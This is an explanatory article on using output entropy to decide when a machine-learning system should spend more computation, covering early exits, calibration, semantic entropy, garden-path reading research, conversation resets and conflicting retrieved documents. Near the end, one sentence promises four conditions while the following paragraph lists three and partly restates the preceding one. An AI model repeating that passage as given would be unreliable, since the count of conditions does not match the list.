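# Output entropy as a trigger for deeper inference: how it works and where it fails

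## Belief states, entropy and the cost of further computation

Entropy gating is a method for deciding how much computation a machine-learning system uses on each input. The system first processes the input with a small amount of computation and produces a probability for every possible answer. It then computes the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when several answers share it. If the entropy is above a set level, the system processes the input again with more computation. Otherwise, it keeps the first answer.

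A small model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For one review, it gives 90 per cent to positive and 10 per cent to negative. For another, which praises the acting and complains about everything else, it gives 50 per cent to each. These probabilities are the system's *belief state*, a technical term that implies nothing about whether a model has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Their entropy is about 0.47 bits for the first review and 1 bit for the second. The *gate* is the rule that compares the entropy with a threshold, and *deeper inference* is the more compute-intensive processing that the gate can trigger. With the threshold at 0.6 bits, the system keeps the small model's answer for the first review and sends the second to, say, a larger model.

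### Shannon's formula

The measure is Shannon entropy, after Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in the 1940s. For n possible answers with probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. An answer with probability p has a *surprisal* of −log₂ p, which is large for improbable answers, and entropy is the average surprisal over all the answers, weighted by probability. For the first review the surprisals are 0.152 and 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. For the second review both surprisals are 1, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Many papers on language models use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

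With two options, entropy carries the same information as the probability of the leading answer. With more options, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the leading answer has probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit when a single rival has the rest and 3.8 bits when fifty rivals share it equally. A gate based only on the leading answer's probability would treat those cases alike.

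The maximum entropy also grows with the number of options, since n equally likely answers have an entropy of log₂ n bits. Dividing by that maximum gives *normalised entropy*, which runs from 0 to 1. One bit is 1.0 with two options but 0.5 with four. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (Zheng, 2026) builds a gate for sequence models on normalised entropy, dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size so that the scale does not depend on the vocabulary. But a large vocabulary compresses the useful part of the scale. If a language model has 150,000 possible tokens (words or word-pieces), the maximum is about 17 bits, and an even choice between two tokens is only 0.06.

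### Early exits

Engineers first used such gates in deep networks to save time. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017; presented at a 2016 conference) added small classifiers, called exits, partway along image-recognition networks. If an exit's entropy fell below a threshold, the network returned its answer; otherwise the image went on through further layers. The last exit always gave an answer. On handwritten digits, 94 per cent of images left at the first exit, and the network ran 5.4 times faster on an ordinary processor with no loss of accuracy. The method worked less well on small photographs. With a 110-layer network, 45 per cent of them reached the last exit, the speed-up was 1.9 times, and accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 per cent.

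In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the design to text classification with BERT, a language network, and put an exit after every layer. On film-review sentiment, one threshold cut running time by 21 per cent and accuracy by 0.2 points, a looser one cut them by 40 per cent and 0.6 points, and the loosest by 47 per cent and 2.1 points. The researchers chose thresholds for each dataset by testing values on development data. The design is still in use. In *Adaptive Compute Efficient Learning via Conceptual-Criticality*, Parra, Bharathi and colleagues (2026) report that a six-layer network with three exits matched the full network's accuracy of about 90.7 per cent while using between 1.04 and 3.15 layers on average, though only on the fairly easy task of sorting news items by topic.

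Early-exit methods use entropy to skip computation on easy inputs. Later systems built on language models often use it to add computation instead. *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps the ordinary computation unchanged and adds more wherever entropy is high.

### Calibration

Both kinds of gate rely on the probabilities being meaningful. A system is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions with a probability of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The expected calibration error measures departures from this. Researchers sort predictions into bins by probability, take the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.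 If a system makes half its predictions at 0.9 and gets 70 per cent of them right, and makes the other half at 0.6 and gets 60 per cent right, its expected calibration error is 0.10.

Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer image network with a 1990s design was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but gave probabilities well above its accuracy. The likely reason, which they don't claim to have proved, is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1.

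An overconfident system produces entropy that is too low for the gate to work properly. If a system gives 90/10 odds on a class of questions where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, its entropy is 0.47 bits, whereas 60/40 odds would give 0.97. With the threshold at 0.6 bits, deeper inference never runs on those questions. A designer can partly correct this by using examples with known answers to adjust the threshold, but no threshold helps if wrong answers have the same entropy as right ones.

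### Token, passage and answer entropy

Unlike a classifier, which gives one output and so has one entropy, a language model generates text token by token, with a new probability distribution over the whole vocabulary each time. At least three different quantities can be called the entropy of that text.

*Token entropy* is the entropy of the distribution for a single next token. It is close to zero for most tokens, because the preceding words nearly determine them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore set their threshold from the model's own output. They run the model once normally, take the 95th percentile of its token entropies, and cap that value at 2.5 nats, the entropy of about twelve equally likely tokens. The gate then fires on roughly one token in twenty. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined the highest-entropy stretches in the text of models that write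 long reasoning before they answer, and found mostly transition words such as "wait" and "check", with few terms from the subject. Such a spike marks a place where the text could change direction, which is not the same as doubt about the result. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should LLMs Reason?* that low next-token entropy does not by itself establish a correct answer.

*Passage entropy* is the average of the token entropies over a stretch of text. *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, calls this average "token entropy", while Xia and colleagues use nearly the same name for the value at a single step, so a threshold from one paper can be meaningless in the other. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about a single important token. In a twenty-token sentence that gives the year of a treaty, nineteen tokens might have 0.05 bits each and the token for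 the year 2 bits. The average is about 0.15 bits, the same as in a sentence where the year is not in doubt and every token has 0.15 bits from variation in wording.

Summing over the passage instead of averaging makes a long answer look less probable than a short one with the same content, because each additional token multiplies the probability of the text by a number below one. The usual correction is to divide the sum by length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which holds in some tasks and fails in others.

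*Answer entropy* is the entropy over final answers. To estimate it, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a program counts how often each answer comes up. Exact matching is enough to count numbers or multiple-choice letters, but not free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives this as the basic problem with token-level scores, which mix variation in language with uncertainty about meaning.

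### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced *semantic entropy* to separate uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

1. The model writes several answers to one question. Farquhar's team use ten.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" alone implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies the full sentence and the full sentence implies it.
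3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model answers the question about France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", each a third of the time. The three wordings begin with different tokens, so the token entropy at the first position is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the entropy over the exact strings is the same. All three mean the same thing, so they form one group with probability 1, and the semantic entropy is zero. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the strings and 0.33 nats over the meanings. Grouping by meaning gives the same 90/10 split as the first film review, though the entropy here is in nats.

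The third step does not strictly need probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues did not have access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they used a discrete version that weights each group by its share of the answers. If seven of ten answers name one city and three name another, the entropy is 0.88 bits. They found that this version performed about as well, but it is coarse. With ten answers, the smallest value above zero is 0.47 bits, when nine answers agree and one differs. An alternative that the model would give 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in ten answers.

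The grouping step can introduce errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping model, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. It matched their labels in 92.7 per cent of cases on one question set and 95.5 per cent on another. Sometimes it is unclear which answers should count as the same. When asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, a model gave 1 October 1998 in some answers and simply 1998 in others. The procedure put these in separate groups and reported high entropy, although the answers did not conflict. Newer variants change only this step. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the implication test with the distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.

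Long answers need extra steps because two paragraphs may agree on some claims and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. They then collected three new answers to each question and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions for each claim.

### What the signal costs

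Token and passage entropy take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes. Answer entropy requires it to write the answer repeatedly. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, timed both kinds of signal on 3,610 questions. With one 7-billion-parameter model, a score from the token probabilities took 0.13 seconds for all the questions, while semantic entropy with five extra answers per question took 1,421 seconds. Across six models, the token-probability score added less than 0.05 per cent to the time for plain answering, and semantic entropy added between 248 and 324 per cent. Writing the extra answers took nearly all of that added time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the same signal without grouping the answers still took 1,374 seconds.

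That much extra compute is easier to justify for catching errors in a medical answer than for gating. If deeper inference takes four times as much compute as the initial pass, a signal that takes two and a half to three times as much as that pass uses up most of the possible saving before the gate makes a decision.

Measuring semantic entropy requires sampling several answers to each question, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a simple classifier to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low from the model's internal activations during one answer. The method samples ten answers per question in training, but afterwards the prediction takes almost no extra computation. They also tried reading the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written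 anything, which is the ideal time to decide whether deeper inference is needed. The probes detected errors less well than full sampling did. Cao and colleagues add together the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", during a single answer. Both methods need access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell access to closed models typically do not give. Someone who can see only the text has to sample repeatedly and count the answers.

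### What the gate can set off

The extra computation takes several forms.

- The rest of the same network, as with early exits.
- Some of the same layers again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-apply the top layers of a finished model to an uncertain token, up to three times.
- A *richer representation*, meaning an internal description of the input that keeps more information and costs more to consult. Zheng runs a cheap network that compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. When the gate fires, the system also looks back at individual earlier positions, whose details the compressed state may have lost.
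- Several candidate continuations in place of one. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) uses the entropy of the next token to guide the branching.
- Longer written reasoning. Xia and colleagues choose between a bare answer, an ordinary reply and a *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
- Further complete attempts with a vote among them, a larger model, or a search for documents that bear on the question.

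The average computation per input is that of the first pass and the signal, plus that of the deeper pass multiplied by the share of inputs that trigger it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeat 10 of the model's 36 layers at most three times for 5 per cent of tokens, which adds about 4 per cent to the computation of an ordinary run. A gate that sends 30 per cent of questions to a model needing ten times the computation brings the average to four times that of the first pass, compared with ten times if the large model handles every question.

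## What happens to entropy when a context upsets an interpretation

New context can undermine an *interpretation*, or reading of the input, that the system had already settled on. If the context leaves the system undecided, entropy rises, and a gate can start deeper inference as soon as the misreading comes to light. But entropy hardly changes when the context moves the system from one confident reading straight to another, so the gate would not start deeper inference.

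"The old man the boat" is a standard example of a garden-path sentence, one whose opening leads the reader to the wrong parse, or grammatical analysis. After the first three words, most readers take "man" to be a noun and expect a verb. The next word, "the", makes that reading very unlikely. The sentence works only if "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat.

### Surprisal, belief change and entropy

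Three quantities matter when the system reads "the": the word's surprisal, the belief change and the entropy afterwards. The belief change measures how much the probabilities of the two parses changed. Entropy depends only on the probabilities at one moment, not on what they were before.

The usual measure of belief change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the options had probabilities q₁ to qₙ before and have p₁ to pₙ now, the divergence of the new belief from the old is

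D = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log₂(pₙ/qₙ)

The divergence between the old and new beliefs is zero if they are the same, and large if the new belief puts most of the probability on an option that the old one had almost excluded. Suppose a system gives 95 per cent to the noun parse and 5 per cent to the verb parse before it reads "the". The table shows some beliefs it might hold afterwards.

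| New belief (noun/verb) | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from 95/5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 10/90 | 0.47 | 3.4 |
| 5/95 | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| 1/99 | 0.08 | 4.2 |

A move to 10/90 reverses the system's view but raises entropy only from 0.29 to 0.47 bits. Of these beliefs, only 50/50 would trigger deeper inference at the 0.6-bit threshold from the film-review example. An exact swap to 5/95 leaves entropy unchanged, and a reversal to an even more confident belief lowers it.

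Surprisal differs from both entropy and belief change. For belief to move from 95/5 to 10/90, "the" must be 171 times as probable under the verb parse as under the noun parse. If its probability is 0.5 under the verb parse, it is about 0.003 under the noun parse. Its overall probability is then 1 in 36, which is a surprisal of 5.2 bits. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) uses a result that splits surprisal into the belief change and a remainder, which is the average surprisal of the word under the updated belief. Here the belief change is 3.4 bits and the remainder is 1.7. The remainder can also be large when belief doesn't change. "The dog chased the table" ends in a much less expected word than "The dog chased the cat", but the grammar is the same, so there is no parse to revise.

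Whether a gate fires also depends on how the evidence is spread out. If two equally strong clues, one after the other, replace the single word "the", belief goes from 95/5 to about 59/41 and then to 10/90. Entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.98 bits, then falls to 0.47. A gate that checks entropy after each clue fires after the first one, but a gate that checks only at the end does not.

By a theorem of information theory, new evidence cannot raise entropy on average across everything that might come next. In the example, entropy is 0.47 bits if the next word is "the" and 0.17 bits if it is anything else. Because "the" has a probability of only 1 in 36, the average is 0.18 bits, down from 0.29. A particular piece of evidence, such as an unexpected word or the result of a test that an agent runs, can still raise entropy. Such a rise is a useful warning, but a system can also abandon its interpretation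 even if entropy does not rise.

### Garden-path sentences in readers and language models

Most research on garden paths concerns surprisal. Surprisal theory holds that a word's reading time is proportional to its surprisal, which a language model can estimate. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019), Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues tested four early neural models on sentences that mislead the reader by omitting a comma, such as "When the dog scratched the vet … took off the muzzle". In all four, surprisal at "took off" was higher without a comma after "scratched" than with one. In the two models with the most training text, the difference was smaller when "struggled", which can't take an object, replaced "scratched". Those two models' predictions therefore depended on an expectation about the sentence's structure, which the later words upset.

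Two 2026 studies compare such measures with the reading times of 2,000 people. The data cover three constructions with 24 sentences each, and every sentence has an unambiguous control.

- "The girl found the lamb remained calm." The reader first thinks that she found the lamb.
- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm." The reader first thinks that she attacked the lamb.
- "The girl fed the lamb remained calm." The reader first thinks that she gave food to the lamb, when in fact someone fed the lamb to her.

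People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the three words starting at "remained" in "fed" sentences than in the control. The language model GPT-2 gives those words about 4 bits more surprisal. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit adds about 2 milliseconds, so surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether people are more surprised than language models because they keep fewer parses in mind. They trained 20 models that predict words and grammatical structure together, and limited the number of parses each could keep to between 1 and 1,000. Keeping between 2 and 10 parses produced larger garden-path effects than keeping 1,000. The effects were smallest with a single parse, which was usually so poor that the control sentences were just as surprising as the garden-path sentences.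 No limit brought the predicted delays anywhere near human delays, and neither did removing every correct parse.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal alone cannot explain the delay, and that readers probably reanalyze the sentence in a second stage when the next word fits none of the parses they have in mind. This resembles a gate followed by deeper inference. They suggest that a spike in surprisal triggers the second stage. A reversal that does not show up in entropy would show up in surprisal.

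Zhou and colleagues measured belief change directly. Their parser hides unread words and gives a probability to every possible parse of the whole sentence. They compared these probabilities before and after each new word using Rényi divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Of the measures they tested, only belief change ranked the constructions as readers did, with "found" sentences the easiest, "attacked" sentences harder and "fed" sentences the hardest. Surprisal predicted that "fed" sentences would be about as easy as "found" sentences. The divergences that give more weight to the most probable parses fitted best.

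Belief change still underestimated the delays, and it was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences within a construction were hardest. Neither study measured entropy. The results matter for gating because the measure that best tracked the differences between constructions compares two belief states, while an entropy gate uses only one.

### Shallow and deep comprehension

People often stop at a plausible reading. In "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", many readers take the last word to be "anecdote". Li and Futrell (2024), in *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension*, describe how a reading develops with processing time. The probability of interpretation w after time t, given the input x, is

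p(w | x) ∝ p₀(w) · exp(−λ₀ · t · d(w, x))

Here p₀(w) is the probability of w before the reader takes in the word, which Li and Futrell get from GPT-2. The distance d(w, x) measures how much w differs from the actual input in spelling or meaning, and λ₀ is a constant. At time zero, a candidate's probability depends only on expectation. As time passes, candidates that differ from the input lose probability until the actual word has nearly all of it.

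*Processing depth* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current reading from the initial expectation, and *effort* is the rate at which depth increases. For the storyteller sentence, with 10,000 common words as candidates, the leading interpretation is first "story", then "anecdote", and then "antidote" after about 5 bits of depth. Effort peaks as "anecdote" gains probability and again as "antidote" replaces it. In the model, a reader moves on when effort falls below a set level, which can happen between the two peaks and leave the reader with "anecdote".

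Entropy can be calculated from Li and Futrell's formula, though they do not do so. Suppose there are only two candidates, "anecdote" with an initial probability of 0.95 and "antidote" with 0.05. Entropy starts at 0.29 bits, rises to 1 bit when the two are equally probable, and falls towards zero as "antidote" takes over. Depth increases throughout, from 0 to 4.3 bits. A system that stops early on "anecdote" can therefore have entropy as low as one that has gone on to read the word correctly.

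On the garden-path data, Li and Futrell's model ranked the constructions as readers did, with the longest delay for "attacked" sentences, followed by "fed" and then "found". Zhou and colleagues used data from the same benchmark but ranked "fed" sentences first, probably because the two studies counted different words. Zhou's team added up the delay over three words, and they note that it appears earlier in "attacked" sentences than in the others. In Li and Futrell's model, "attacked" sentences are slow because only a comma separates them from a more probable sentence, so evidence for the correct reading builds up slowly. The model considers only a few closely matched candidate sentences and represents interpretations as strings of words, without grammatical structure.

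### Ambiguous words in context

Context usually settles which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. "Ruler" alone might mean a measuring stick or a monarch, but the rest of the sentence normally makes clear which. Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020), in *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, define a word's ambiguity as the entropy of its meanings given only the word itself, so a word with four equally likely dictionary senses has 2 bits of ambiguity. They expected writers to make up for ambiguity with more informative contexts.

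In Wikipedia text from 18 languages, more ambiguous words were easier to predict from the words around them, with correlations ranging from −0.31 in Portuguese to −0.55 in Yoruba. The same neural network estimated both quantities, which may have inflated these figures. Measuring ambiguity by counting dictionary senses instead, in six languages, gave correlations between −0.07 and −0.14 in five and about zero in Finnish. This is indirect evidence, because the study measured how predictable a word is in its context, and a predictable word can still have an uncertain sense.

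Blacoe (2015), in *On Quantum Generalizations of Information-Theoretic Measures and their Contribution to Distributional Semantics*, summarises results from models that represent a word as a set of senses with probabilities. In worked examples, adding an adjective or a relative clause to a noun lowered the noun's entropy, and a sentence generally had lower entropy than its words. Entropy thus normally falls as context builds up, even when the context favours a wrong reading.

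### Surprising text and token entropy

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy itself. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-70B a fixed text, added one token and recorded the entropy of the model's next prediction. The added tokens ranged from the one the model thought most likely to much less likely ones. If H is the entropy before the added token, S the token's surprisal and H′ the entropy after it, the results roughly followed

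(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

Since H is the average surprisal the model expects, S − H is the excess surprisal. The more surprising the token, the more entropy rose. The slope a was similar in all conditions. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers also shifted the model's internal activations along a direction that tracks the latest token's surprisal. Shifting them towards higher surprisal raised the entropy of the next prediction, which is evidence of a causal link.

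Another of their experiments comes closer to upsetting a settled interpretation. When a model trained to follow instructions is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it has usually chosen a food before it writes anything. G. and Lindsey started the answer themselves with the words "Haggis is" and measured the average entropy of the text that followed. For comparison, they used the same opening after a request to describe haggis. In all eight subject areas they tried, entropy was higher when the opening conflicted with the model's own choice. In the base model, which has not had this training, the effect was reversed, probably because the model hadn't chosen a food and the opening narrowed its options.

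Token entropy also depends on who wrote the text. The instruction-trained model's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages without chat formatting. A web page or a tool's output may therefore raise entropy without contradicting anything. The experiments did not include long agent runs in which the model's own text alternates with such material.

### Resetting a conversation when entropy jumps

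ERGO, short for "Entropy-guided Resetting for Generation Optimization", uses a rise in entropy to detect that a conversation has gone wrong. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that language models do much worse when a user gives a task in pieces over several turns than when the user gives it all at once. For example, if a user asks for a program that sorts a list and mentions only later that the list contains dates, the model may already have written one for numbers.

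1. After each reply, a program averages the entropies of its tokens.
2. It subtracts the average for the previous reply. If the increase is above a threshold, it starts a reset.
3. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
4. A new instance of the model, with no memory of the conversation, answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

The rewritten prompt leaves out the model's earlier replies, along with any wrong assumptions in them. ERGO compares the entropies of two turns, but their difference does not measure belief change. In the table above, the swap from 95/5 to 5/95 gives a difference of zero.

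The researchers set each model's threshold using the entropy increases in about 80 conversation turns from a set of school arithmetic problems. They chose the percentile that matched the model's accuracy on such problems, so a model that solves about 90 per cent of them got the 90th percentile. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o, and each model kept the same threshold for every task. The five tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, captioning tables and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 100 questions, except captioning, which had 50, and each was run three times.

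The table gives average scores out of 100 over the five tasks. The last column is a rough estimate based on the average number of turns between resets, at about six turns per conversation.

| Model | Task given all at once | Task in pieces | In pieces, with ERGO | Resets per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 51 | 76 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 56 | 77 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 44 | 72 | 21 |
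| Phi-4 | 65 | 36 | 59 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 29 | 51 | 120 |

Khalid and colleagues report an average gain of 56.6 per cent over conversations without resets, and the gap between a model's best and worst runs fell by 35.3 per cent. The gains for the three GPT models are larger than the resets seem able to explain. A reset can help only the conversation in which it happens, so 12 resets per 100 conversations should add at most about 12 points, but GPT-4o gained about 24. One possible reason is that the reset figures are averages over tasks and may understate the total. Another is that the researchers took the scores without resets from the earlier study instead of rerunning those conversations.

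They also tested whether the timing of resets matters, on three tasks with 50 questions each, using only Llama 3.1 8B. They compared ERGO with resets at random times and with a fixed schedule of one reset after every five pieces of the task. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points with 96 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 26 points with 44. ERGO's advantage there could come from having more than twice as many resets. Tool calls are a better test, because ERGO gained the most with the fewest resets (41). It gained 12.5 points, against 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random resets, but its 4-point lead over the fixed schedule is only two questions out of 50.

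Other checks support parts of ERGO's design. Lowering Llama's threshold to zero, so that any increase in entropy caused a reset, led to more resets but the same or worse results. In Phi-4, changes in entropy barely correlated with changes in reply length, so ERGO was not simply reacting to longer answers. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 51 to 57. That method supplies the same information as ERGO but keeps the old replies, so much of ERGO's benefit may come from removing them. None of these tests shows that entropy jumped at the turns where the model had misunderstood the task.

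### Documents that contradict the model

Many question-answering systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, and a document may contradict what the model learned in training. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports results for 2,000 answers from such a system that appear to support using entropy as a warning. Average token entropy correlated at 0.85 with the rate of made-up answers. Of the answers with entropy below 0.6, 94 per cent were factually supported, while 72 per cent of those with entropy above 1.8 were made up. In 67 of 100 high-entropy failures the researchers examined, the top search result was on the right subject but factually contradictory. Because the sample included only high-entropy failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often a contradictory document misled the model while entropy stayed low.

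Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Average accuracy was 82.4 per cent with no page, 91.6 per cent with the correct page, and 42.5 per cent with the wrong page alone. With the wrong page, the expected calibration error was 0.456, which fits models that gave their answers an average probability of nearly 0.9. A correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one only 47.7 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. An entropy gate would do no better, because with only two possible answers, entropy depends only on the probability of the chosen one.

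Adding a page that contradicted the one already in the prompt did not always raise entropy. Adding the wrong page to the correct one raised average entropy in all six models. But when the prompt had only the wrong page, adding the correct one in front of it lowered entropy in four of the six. Reversing the order of the two pages changed 18.6 per cent of the answers, while average confidence differed by only 0.011 between the two orders.

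When asked without any page whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with a probability that rounds to 1.000. With only the page supporting the wrong answer, it answered no with the same rounded probability. The reported probabilities imply a divergence of about 24 bits between the two answer distributions, but entropy was practically zero both times. With both pages, the model gave whichever answer the first page supported, again with near certainty.

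The models in this test had to answer immediately, with any reasoning mode turned off, so larger models that reason first may be less easily misled. The newest of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, was the least sensitive to the order of the pages, but when given only the wrong page it answered correctly 36.5 per cent of the time, the second-lowest score.

Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect confident errors from the uncertainty scores and the content of the question and documents. With only the wrong page in the prompt, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 71.8 per cent of the time. But they trained it on examples from that same condition, and someone running a real system doesn't know in advance whether the document is wrong. A version trained instead on the drop in confidence compared with having only the correct page did so 46.0 per cent of the time.

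*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found the same weakness earlier, in a model that read 100 passages per question. The researchers changed the names in some of the passages so that they pointed to different answers. They expected the model's confidence to fall as the passages disagreed more, but found no clear link between its confidence and the share of altered passages. One possible reason is that the model ignored many of the passages.

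Later methods adjust how much a model relies on a document while it writes. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) bases the adjustment on next-token entropy. *CoCoA* (2025) compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the document and combines two signals. One is a Rényi divergence, which measures how much the document has changed the prediction. The other is the entropy without the document minus the entropy with it, which is positive when the document has made the model more certain. On the cholesterol question, the entropy difference would be close to zero and the divergence very large. Calculating either signal requires running the model with and without the document for each token, which roughly doubles the computation.

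## Deciding whether further computation is worth its cost

An entropy gate uses uncertainty as a substitute for the *value of computation*, which is harder to measure. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from computing further, minus the cost of computing. The idea comes from *Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991), where metareasoning means reasoning about how much to reason.

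At any moment a system has a best available action given its belief state. For a system that answers questions, the actions are the answers it could give. Further computation changes the belief state and may change the best action. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011), which applies the theory to a class of search problems that includes Sudoku, sets out the calculation. In simplified form it is

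value = E[U(new best action) − U(old best action)] − cost

U is the expected utility of an action under the updated beliefs, and E averages over the possible results of the computation. If the computation can't change the action, it has no value, so its net value is negative once its cost is subtracted.

Suppose a system assigns 80 per cent probability to "yes" and 20 per cent to "no", and further reasoning has a 75 per cent chance of raising "yes" to 90 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of lowering it to 50 per cent. "No" never becomes the better answer, so further reasoning leaves the system's accuracy at 80 per cent, even though it reduces expected entropy from 0.72 to 0.60 bits.

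*Cognitive Friction* (Di Gioia, 2026) describes an agent that gathers evidence by querying tools. It scores each possible query by the expected fall in entropy, minus a penalty for delay and network congestion, and stops when no query has a positive score. In a simulated emergency diagnosis task, the agent scored 36 points higher on a measure of patient viability than agents that chose queries greedily. Better stopping alone gained at most 4 points, so most of the improvement came from choosing better queries.

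Di Gioia's rule also looks only one query ahead. That worked in the simulation, but elsewhere it can make the rule stop too early. For example, if three of four sampled answers agree, one more answer can't overturn the majority, but three more could.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and deeper inference subtracts 0.1 from the score. A system receives three questions, each with two possible answers.

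- A long multiplication. The system is at 50/50, and working through the steps would make it right 90 per cent of the time.
- A coin toss. The system is at 50/50, and no amount of reasoning predicts a fair coin.
- A famous riddle with one detail changed. The system gives the well-known answer with 95 per cent confidence, but on riddles like this it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Careful reading would raise that to 90 per cent.

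| Question | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy now | Accuracy after deeper inference | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 50% | 90% | +0.3 |
| Coin toss | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | −0.1 |
| Riddle | 0.29 | 60% | 90% | +0.2 |

With the threshold at 0.6 bits, an entropy gate runs deeper inference on the multiplication and the coin toss and skips the riddle. This gains 0.2 in total over answering everything immediately, compared with 0.4 for running deeper inference on all three questions and 0.5 for running it only on the multiplication and the riddle. The gate does better than running deeper inference on everything when many questions are easy. If the system also had to answer three questions that it already gets right, running deeper inference on everything would gain only 0.1, while the gate would still gain 0.2.

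The system can't find the right policy just by putting its own probabilities into the formula. For the riddle, those probabilities give 0.9 − 0.95 − 0.1 = −0.15, so the system would skip a computation whose actual value is +0.2.

### When an entropy threshold makes the same decisions

For a question with two possible answers, let a be the accuracy of the first answer, b the accuracy after deeper inference, u the worth of a right answer and c the cost of the deeper inference. The value of computation is u(b − a) − c, and deeper inference is worthwhile when this is positive. An entropy threshold gives the same decisions as this rule under four conditions.

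For output entropy to be a good guide to when further computation is worth its cost, three conditions must hold. The system must be calibrated, so that its confidence equals a, the probability that its current answer is correct. A riddle that the system answers confidently but wrongly breaks this condition. The stakes u and the cost c of further computation must be similar across questions. Finally, the gain in accuracy from further computation, b − a, must grow with uncertainty. This fails when the system is asked to predict a coin toss, because its uncertainty is high but more computation doesn't help.

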